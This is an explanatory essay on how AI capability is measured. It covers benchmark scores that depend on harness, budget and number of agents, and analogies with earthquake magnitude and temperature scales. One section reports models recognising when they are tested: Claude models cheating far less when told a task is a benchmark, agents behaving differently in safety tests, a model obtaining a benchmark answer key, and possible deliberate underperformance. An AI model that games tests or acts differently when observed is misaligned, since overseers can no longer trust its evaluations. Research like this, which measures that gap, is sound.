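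### An avalanche in mathematics

AI has improved faster in mathematics. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school contest in 2024. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open Erdős problems, though perhaps ones nobody had seriously tried to solve, and later that year AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

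Every stage had a weaker one before it, which fits Christiano's view. But the value of the work didn't rise in proportion to capability. Models that failed at school contests contributed nothing to research, and two years later AI was producing hundreds of important results. That fits Yudkowsky's claim that a system with most of the technology may have very little of the impact. FrontierMath's hardest tier was saturated within 14 months, so the framework failed in the way one would expect from a fast rise.

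There may also have been a change in kind. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. Both can be right. Mathematicians who can solve hard problems can usually also find new questions and fields, but AI may have the first ability without the second, and a single axis for mathematics would not show that.

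### Will AI research go the same way?

Patel used to think superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and mathematics is a large part of the reason. He thinks AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does, because developers care more about whether a method works than whether it yields a new theory. Much of the work is patiently combining ideas from neighbouring fields. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by doing this.

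He also cites figures from inside the companies. Between the beginning of summer 2026 and the end of August, the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000. This figure measures how much they use AI but not how much it helps them. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

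The forecast from Anthropic's figures, in which the share rose from 1% to 26%, depends on the curve fitted to them. A straight line reaches 90% around the end of 2027, while a logistic curve reaches it in early 2027. Two data points are too few to tell which is right, and the last few per cent may be much harder than either curve suggests.

METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is better evidence of a feedback loop, and it surprised many forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The finding counts against the view that AI would help research only slightly at this stage. METR also saw no strong bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

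Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can pursue without gaming them. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as loss on unseen text and how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. He would also test whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He thinks researchers would notice general improvements, since these show up on many such measures.

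His argument for an explosion therefore depends on some measures continuing to work during it. If thousands of AI researchers spent a year improving one score, they would be optimizing it harder than anyone has optimized a benchmark so far. Loss alone would be a poor target, since it barely changed when reasoning models arrived. Several unrelated measures would be harder to game at once, but someone would still have to check that they stayed correlated.

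### Erdil, Kokotajlo and the missing middle

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computers, and each improvement helps them find more, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

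Erdil and Kokotajlo both consider the danger serious enough to need a plan, but it may take a long time for evidence to show which view is closer to the truth. Three years without an explosion would be 80% to 90% likely on Erdil's view and just under 50% likely on Kokotajlo's, so that outcome would favour Erdil's view by a factor of only about two. Some of Erdil's shorter-term predictions are easier to check. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Checking these predictions doesn't depend on how a capability scale is spaced.

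Christiano now sounds much closer to Kokotajlo than the label "slow takeoff" might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that, without a slowdown, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. If that happened and the economy then doubled within a year, his forecast that a four-year doubling would come first would be wrong. Weaker versions of AI would still have come first, but without the economic effects he expected. Economic output would have been a poor early warning, even though capability had risen continuously.

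### Following the loop all the way round

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into stages:

higher index score → more research labour → more total research effort → higher index score.

He thinks METR's evidence strengthens the first stage most. Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of progress, but useful research labour grew much more than he would have expected from that. The last stage also looks a little stronger, because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, seem to have come more easily than before.

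The evidence on the middle stage is weaker. The pace of progress doubled although training computation didn't grow any faster, so extra labour clearly helps. If AI caused the whole doubling, the simple waiting-time model above implies that researchers spend at most half their time waiting for experiments. But the doubling wouldn't show whether they wait a quarter of the time, which would cap the speed-up at four times, or a tenth, which would cap it at ten times. Davidson first wrote that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views. Six days later he said only that it counted against the most extreme one, and he still thinks an explosion "is far from inevitable".

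The spacing of the index affects his estimates for the first and last stages, but not the strength of the whole loop. If we stretched the top of the scale so that the same gain in capability counted as twice as many points, each point would bring half as much extra labour, but the same research effort would produce twice as many points, so the two changes would cancel out. An index with uneven steps can still help show whether AI progress is self-reinforcing, as long as researchers measure every stage over the same stretch of the scale.

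## What is measured when a score depends on setup, budget and the model's own behaviour?

Capability indexes and time horizons assign their numbers to models, but a model never takes a test alone. Someone writes its instructions, chooses its tools, decides what it can remember between steps, and limits how much it may spend and how many copies of it run at once. A score therefore has at least four inputs:

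score = f(model, setup, budget, copies).

We can compare two models' scores directly only if the setup, the budget and the models' own behaviour are the same. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize, shows how much the setup can matter. In March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

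### Scoring a game without instructions

Players of ARC-AGI-3 must work out for themselves what the controls do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it.

For each level, the score compares the number of actions a model takes, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median for the people who completed the level:

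level score = min(1.15, h/a)².

If people need 20 actions and a model needs 40, the model gets a quarter of the credit for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. A game's score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

Under this formula, weak results all score close to zero. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using three times as many actions as people, would score 0.7%. That is more than the 0.5% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored in March, when it led the official leaderboard. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

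The formula hides differences between models that are better than people. GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The formula treats any advantage above 15% as 15%, so that one lucky exploit can't dominate a game's score, and it caps each game's score at 100%. A model that needed a tenth of the human number of actions would therefore score no higher. The formula also counts only actions in the game, however much computation a model uses to choose them, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out.

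### One model, two scores

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on these games in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise long histories. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

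ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Of the two November models, Fable 5.2 is almost nine points ahead on the standard setup and two points behind on the adapted one, so their ranking depends on the setup. Mowshowitz reports the standard scores, and the adapted scores come from ARC Prize's results page.

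The setup also affects comparisons over time. A widely shared comparison put GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different setups, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. That is still a very large gain, but part of the rise in the shared comparison came from better software around the model.

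ARC Prize has good reason to want a plain setup, because a high score with a harness built for particular games partly measures the ingenuity of the people who built it. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested them on other games. On a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without that harness.

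Keeping a model's reasoning is different because it's a general setting that contains no information about these games. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also play worse. The adapted score is therefore a better guide to what customers can do with a model. The standard score shows how well a model performs with only the notes it keeps, under the same conditions for every company's models. ARC Prize says the two setups measure different things, and François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts special settings if developers report them clearly along with the cost, according to The Decoder.

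### Ten thousand agents

The number of copies can matter even more than the harness. When OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. If all of them had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or 440 work years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

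It's hard to say exactly what system achieved this. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. After a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The staff also passed useful ideas between groups and switched to a further trained version of the model partway through. They had started the work because of rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and OpenAI could not rule out that data from outside mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. The result shows what people, agents and a large budget could do together, but it doesn't give a score that we could compare with another model's.

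An ordinary benchmark would also have been unlikely to predict it. Suppose one agent has a 0.05% chance of solving a problem. In a test with 100 attempts, the score would be zero 95% of the time. Yet 10,000 agents working independently would have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one solution, because

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10,000 ≈ 0.993.

If one agent had no chance of success, 10,000 independent agents would have none either, but the small test would probably give a score of zero whether the chance was zero or just very low.

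OpenAI's agents shared their work, so they weren't independent. Sharing could make a group much better than the formula suggests, since one agent can build on another's partial result, or worse, if an early mistake spreads. Evaluators can't tell which effect is larger from a single agent's score, so they would have to test groups of several sizes.

### A falling price

The same budget also buys more each year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

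If the price falls 13-fold a year, a $5 million research effort would cost about $385,000 after one year and $30,000 after two. Many universities could then afford work that had been possible for only a few companies. But Epoch's estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and large research projects may not follow the same trend. The decline also slows, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other researchers' estimates of a 24-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and a threefold fall on another.

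*The Price of Progress* also finds that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. The cost of reaching any given score falls, while developers spend more to set new records. A chart of record scores alone therefore can't show how much of the progress came from better models and how much from higher spending.

### Reporting a curve

Evaluators could test each model at several budgets and report the whole curve. The table shows the share of tasks that two invented models solve.

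| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 15% |
| $10 | 50% | 38% |
| $100 | 56% | 62% |
| $1,000 | 58% | 80% |

Model A is better at $10 and Model B is better at $100. A capability index that used only the $10 scores would rank A first and miss B's ability to turn extra spending into results. Now suppose both models become 13 times cheaper to run. Ten dollars then buys what $130 bought before, so B leads at $10 too, although neither model has changed. (Epoch's 13-fold figure compares the cheapest way to reach a score at each date, so it includes the effect of new models and may overstate the change for a fixed pair.)

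ARC Prize already reports scores at more than one budget. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) gave o3's results at two levels of computation, one 172 times the other. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots score against cost, with a line joining each model's results at different reasoning levels. Curves like these could help test METR's idea that models differ in how well they use extra output.

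However, a model's reasoning setting is a poor substitute for a budget. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for about $48,000 and 62.7% at maximum effort for about $26,000. More thinking made the run cheaper, probably because the model wasted fewer moves. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort. Evaluators who want to plot scores against cost should therefore set spending limits or use what each run actually cost.

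Whether Astra is more efficient than people also depends on whether we count actions or money. It needs about half as many actions, but its 99.9% run cost roughly $340 per game. That is almost 20 times the roughly $18, bonus included, that ARC Prize paid its human testers for each game they completed. If Epoch's 13-fold trend applied to these games, the cost gap would close in about 14 months.

Curves are expensive to measure, since the six runs on the standard setup cost about $240,000 in total. They also end at the largest budget tested. Epoch's test of open Erdős problems allows $300 per problem, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% is weak evidence of what it could solve with $1 million per problem. A curve that looks flat at $300 might rise again with more agents or a better way of organising them.

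### When a model recognises the test

Even with a fixed setup and budget, a test may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. A restaurant, for example, may clean its kitchen more thoroughly if the owner knows an inspector is coming. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

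*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that evaluation awareness grows with model size, so stronger systems will probably have more of it.

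Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than one percentage point when they seemed to be under observation. Another study it cites found little connection between models' statements about being in a test and their behaviour.

A newer model reacted much more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often two Claude models took an improper shortcut available in a task. In some runs, the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

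| Model | Cheating without the notice | Cheating with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model looks better by 23 points in the first column and by 46 in the second. One sentence in the instructions doubled the apparent progress between generations. The comparison rests on one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

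Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models they tested at OpenAI made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. An agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning. The notice in peralice's experiment mentioned behaviour, so it may have worked by revealing the test's purpose.

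Evaluation awareness can create a trend where none exists. Suppose two generations of models both behave well 80% of the time in real use and 95% of the time when they recognise a test. The older generation recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 60%. Their test scores are then

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 80 = 83% and 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89%.

The newer generation appears six points safer, although it behaves the same in real use. If models did worse in the tests they recognised, the newer generation would appear less safe. In either case, the tests lack measurement invariance.

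Capability tests are less affected when a model recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, and recognising a test doesn't enable a model to prove a theorem it otherwise couldn't. But the model could deliberately underperform, or get the answer without using the ability being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a test of web research and obtained the answer key.

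### Correcting for recognition

Developers have begun to measure the problem. Anthropic's investigators examine a model's internal states during safety tests, and an AI judge then rates whether awareness of the test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the judge's threshold in 43% of test transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But it objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. To recover the 80% in the example above, we would need to know both that models recognise 60% of tests and how they behave in those tests.

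Researchers can sometimes reduce the effect by adjusting a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which this made a model behave in a test as it did with real users. The researchers had trained that model to behave differently in tests, so they knew the correct result. Nobody knows the correct result for an ordinary model, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators may not have.

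*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Declining was more informative than publishing a doubtful score, but it left open whether the model was safe.

OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, which is the most direct check because nobody has to read a model's internal states. Evaluators can use the gap to correct the scores of models already in use. For a new model, they would have to assume that the gap was about the same as for its predecessor, and the case of Fable 5.2 suggests that it can change a lot in one generation. Comparing recognised with unrecognised tests would avoid that assumption, but it gets harder as models improve. A model that recognises 60% of 1,000 tests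 leaves 400 for comparison, but one that recognises 99% leaves only ten, which may be unusual in other ways.

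## Could a scale be defined that does not depend on today's models?

Capability indexes take their units from particular models and benchmarks, and time horizons take theirs from human workers. Seismologists and physicists once had similar problems with scales tied to particular instruments. They extended those scales far beyond their original range, and AI researchers can compare their own methods with the ones used there.

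### Earthquakes too large for the scale

Charles Richter's earthquake magnitude scale, published in 1935, uses the height of the trace that an earthquake leaves on a seismograph, adjusted for distance. Each extra point means a trace ten times as high. The scale has no upper limit in principle, but *A Moment Magnitude Scale* (Hanks and Kanamori, 1979) reports that it levels off near 7, and that a later scale, which uses slower waves along the Earth's surface, levels off at about 8.3.

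Richter's magnitudes depend on waves that take about one second to pass. A great earthquake can tear hundreds of kilometres of a fault, but the strength of its one-second waves depends on how the rock breaks in each small patch, so beyond a certain size a longer tear hardly makes them any higher. *The energy release in great earthquakes* (Kanamori, 1977) explains that a scale saturates once the tear is longer than the waves it uses, which are usually 5 to 50 kilometres long. A benchmark of one-hour problems has a similar weakness, because a system that learns to manage month-long projects may score no higher on it.

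The solution was to measure the earthquake itself. Its seismic moment, M₀, is the stiffness of the rock times the area of fault that slipped times the average distance it slipped. Hanks and Kanamori turned this into a magnitude, with M₀ in dyne-centimetres:

M = (2/3) log₁₀ M₀ − 10.7.

Each extra point means a moment about 32 times as large.

The largest earthquake ever recorded struck Chile in 1960. *Revisiting the 1960 Chilean Earthquake* (Kanamori, 2010) matches one of the earthquake's seismograms with a moment of 2.7 × 10³⁰ dyne-centimetres. The logarithm of that moment is 30.43. Two thirds of this is 20.29, and subtracting the constant 10.7 gives an M of about 9.6. (Kanamori gives 9.55, because the constant was 10.73 before rounding.) The table compares the Chilean earthquake with the San Francisco earthquake of 1906.

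| Earthquake | Surface-wave magnitude | Seismic moment (dyne-cm) | Moment magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 1906 | 8.25 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 7.7 |
| Chile, 1960 | 8.5 | 2.7 × 10³⁰ | 9.6 |

The surface-wave magnitude for the Chilean earthquake comes from Abe and Kanamori's *Magnitudes of great shallow earthquakes from 1953 to 1977* and was the highest of that period. So the old scale ranked it first, but only a quarter of a point above the San Francisco earthquake, even though its moment was almost 700 times as large.

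The new scale also matched the old ones where those still worked. Seismologists had separately compared seismic moments with Richter magnitudes in California and with surface-wave magnitudes worldwide, and had found almost identical formulas. Moment magnitude therefore agrees with Richter's scale from about 3 to 7 and with the surface-wave scale from about 5 to 7.5, so old records could still be compared with new ones.

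The two scales can still give different magnitudes for the same earthquake. One near Point Mugu, California, in 1973 measured 5.9 on Richter's scale and only 5.3 on the new one, because it produced unusually strong one-second waves. An engineer who wants to know how hard the ground will shake may care more about those waves than about the moment. Similarly, an AI scale tied to some underlying quantity could be sound but still a poor guide to the effects people care about.

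Seismologists can also check an earthquake's moment without a seismograph, by measuring how far the land rose or sank. For the Chile earthquake, two such studies gave magnitudes of 9.26 and 9.45, while Kanamori's slides show 9.35 and 9.55 from seismic records. The highest magnitude corresponds to almost three times the moment of the lowest, but all four are far above the point where the old scales level off.

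### Thermometers that disagree

Scientists had to extend thermometers to both higher and lower temperatures, and *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) traces how they did it. Johann Gmelin's mercury thermometer froze during an expedition to Siberia that began in 1733, and he took its reading of −120 °F for the temperature of the air. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point as −40.5 °C with a thermocouple, which turns a temperature difference into an electric current. Six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. Pouillet had also checked the thermocouple against the expansion of air, so three different physical effects supported the result.

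Agreement at a scale's fixed points is much weaker evidence. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water because their makers mark them that way. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26, according to NYU's slides. The Epoch Capabilities Index also has two fixed points, and another index with the same fixed points could space all the other models differently.

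The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the heat of kilns, far above the boiling point of mercury. In 1782 he introduced a scale based on small pieces of clay, which shrink as they get hotter. To convert his degrees to Fahrenheit, he used the expansion of a piece of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He concluded that his scale started at 1,077 °F and that each of his degrees equalled 130 Fahrenheit degrees. Silver melted at 28 on his scale, so he put its melting point at

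1,077 + 28 × 130 = 4,717 °F.

The modern figure is about 1,760 °F. Wedgwood's method gave 17,977 °F for cast iron, and the modern figure is about 2,100 to 2,200 °F.

Wedgwood linked his clay scale to the existing one through a silver scale that overlapped with both, much as Epoch links easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both. The links failed because he had overestimated the temperature at which things glow red and had no good reason to think that clay shrinks evenly. An error in the conversion hardly matters just above the overlap, but it grows with every further degree.

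His critics used melting ice, the expansion of platinum and the time that hot objects took to cool, among other methods. Chang argues that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's clay. They gave melting points for gold anywhere from about 1,300 to 2,600 °F, against Wedgwood's 5,237. But they relied on different effects and still came much closer to one another than to Wedgwood, which was a good reason to believe them. (Gold melts at about 1,950 °F.)

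### A temperature scale without a thermometer

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition that did not depend on mercury, air or any other substance. In 1854 he based one on an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat Q₁ at a hot place, turns some of it into work and gives off the remaining heat, Q₂, at a cold place. Thomson defined the two temperatures by

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

If the engine takes in 400 joules and gives off 300, the absolute temperature of the hot place is four thirds that of the cold one. The result is the same whether the engine contains steam, air or anything else. Similarly, a measure of AI capability would have to not depend on what the system is made of.

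Nobody can build a perfect heat engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how real gases differ from an ideal one and used the differences to correct ordinary air thermometers. According to NYU's slides, the correction at 300 °C was only 0.41 degrees. The calculation was partly circular because it used uncorrected thermometer readings, and later physicists repeated it with the corrected ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes Chang's general account of this process, "epistemic iteration", in which each round starts from the existing standard and improves it.

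However, making a temperature scale independent of any substance did not settle the size of a degree. Thomson had proposed another such scale in 1848, on which a degree was the drop in temperature that yields a fixed amount of work from a unit of heat. A reading of 200 °C on an air thermometer was about 180 on that scale. Thomson replaced it after he accepted that engines turn heat into work, and the new version agreed closely with the air thermometer. Similarly, if AI researchers found one definition of a capability scale that worked for every possible system, they might find others that spaced its levels differently.

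### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt at such a definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The intelligence of an agent π is

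Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward, at most 1, in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

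There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Agents that prefer simple explanations will do better on average if simple environments count for more.

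The formula has much of what a scale for unfamiliar systems needs. It requires only that an agent can receive information and act, so it applies equally to a person, a language model or a thousand cooperating programs. It also rewards breadth, so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can determine K. Finding a short program for an environment shows that K is no larger than that program's length, but there is no general way to prove that an even shorter one doesn't exist. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates approach the true value as computation grows without limit. Nobody could realize Kelvin's definition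 exactly either, but physicists could work out how far their thermometers were from it, whereas there is no general way to know how large the remaining error is in an estimate of universal intelligence.

Even the exact score might give us little information about very capable systems. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 typed characters, would have a weight of around 10⁻³⁰¹. Most work that people want AI to do would presumably take a far longer program to describe. Two systems could differ enormously at one such job and still have practically the same score, unless the difference also showed up in many simpler environments.

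### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on its language, which the theory represents by a reference machine. Changing the machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits. That makes little difference to the length of a long program, but a 20-bit change in K changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of machine can distort the score. Suppose the chosen machine gives 99.9% of the total weight to an environment in which the first action determines whether the agent gets the maximum reward forever or no reward at all. Any agent that makes the right first choice then scores above 0.999, and any agent that makes the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. On a suitable machine, even an agent that always does nothing can score arbitrarily close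 to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

Prediction doesn't have this problem, because a program that predicts a sequence receives the right answer after every guess. A badly chosen machine therefore causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent receives only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial assumptions imply that an action is disastrous, it may never try the action and find out otherwise. This is one reason to take prediction loss seriously as a candidate for an underlying quantity, even though loss misses much of what reinforcement learning adds.

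Researchers could agree to use an ordinary programming language and ignore the strange machines, but the ranking of agents would then depend on which language they chose. The 10.7 in the magnitude formula is also a convention, but changing it moves all earthquakes up or down together, while changing the machine can put the worst agent above the best. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. If a natural machine had to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, researchers would still have to choose the standard.

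*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also objects to the weights. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for favouring the simple ones. The objection is persuasive if the aim is to measure what AI can do in the world, because the environments that matter most to people are not especially simple.

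### How efficiently a system learns

ARC's creator, François Chollet, proposed a different definition in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can buy it with enough training data or build it in by hand. Intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

efficiency = skill gained on unfamiliar tasks / (prior knowledge + experience).

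Chollet's full formula also gives more credit for tasks that differ more from what the system has met before.

This definition could still distinguish two systems that both eventually get full marks, since one may have needed far less practice. The main objection is that nobody knows how to measure the denominator for a modern AI model. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game, A after 100 rounds and B after 10,000. Counting only those rounds, A is 100 times as efficient. But if A's pretraining gave it relevant knowledge equivalent to a million rounds, and B started with none, B is about 100 times as efficient as A. ARC-AGI-3 counts a model's actions in each game but not what it learned in pretraining, so it measures only part of what Chollet defined.

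Chollet's solution was to test people and machines on puzzles that assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the test depend on knowledge that people share. Learning efficiency is also different from power, since a slow learner that has already mastered every science may matter more than a quick one that has just started.

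### Difficulty without test-takers

In item response theory, a question's difficulty depends on who took the test. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked since the 1990s on ways to calculate difficulty from the task itself. *Universal Intelligence* suggests a similar starting point, calling a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. By this definition, a problem can be easy even in a complex environment, as in a very complicated game where every move wins.

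One of Hernández-Orallo's measures adds the length of a solution to the logarithm of its running time:

difficulty = the smallest value of (length in bits + log₂ of the number of steps) among all adequate solutions.

A 40-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gives a difficulty of 40 + log₂ 1,024 = 50. There are 2⁴⁰ programs of 40 bits, and running each for 1,024 steps takes 2⁵⁰ steps, so difficulty is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the work needed to find a solution by blind search. Each extra point doubles that work. A system's ability could then be defined as the highest difficulty at which it usually succeeds. This scale would have no upper limit and would not require comparing the system with humans or other models.

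Hernández-Orallo used this approach to build a test of letter sequences, and people did worse on the sequences with higher calculated difficulty. Realistic tasks are the main problem, because any known solution sets only an upper limit on a task's difficulty. A computer might need about 10³⁰ steps to rule out an easier solution when that limit is 100. If someone discovers a much shorter proof of a theorem, the theorem's difficulty rating falls even though the theorem hasn't changed. An unsolved problem has no known upper limit.

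The measure also assumes a solver with no prior knowledge. A program that recognises cats in photographs is long, yet small children find the task easy. Few adults could multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, though a very short program can do it. Like people, a trained model starts with a great deal of knowledge, so calculated difficulty may predict its successes poorly. ADeLe's demand ratings use written guides instead of the calculation, but they depend on human judgment.

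### What AI measurement has so far

AI researchers have plenty of overlap between old and new benchmarks, but it does more to preserve the meaning of old scores than to validate new ones at the top of the scale. Wedgwood also had overlap, and his example shows that it can't validate a scale far beyond the range where other instruments have checked it.

AI researchers have fewer independent instruments than the number of charts suggests. The capability indexes and time horizons rely heavily on mathematics and programming, so their agreement is more like that of several mercury thermometers than that of Pouillet's three different effects. Loss does work on a different principle, and in 2026 it disagreed with the indexes. Such a disagreement can show researchers where to look for a wrong assumption, as it did when mercury and alcohol thermometers differed. Controlled trials of AI's effect on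 real work and contests between AI systems could provide further checks, since neither needs a benchmark with an answer key.

Such a scale would need an underlying quantity to measure, and none has been identified. Training computation has clear physical units, but it is an input to capability rather than a measure of it. Loss measures only prediction. There may be no single quantity to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt that concepts such as poverty cover too many different things for one number to represent them without losing meaning. If general capability is also such a concept, several scales would be more accurate than one.

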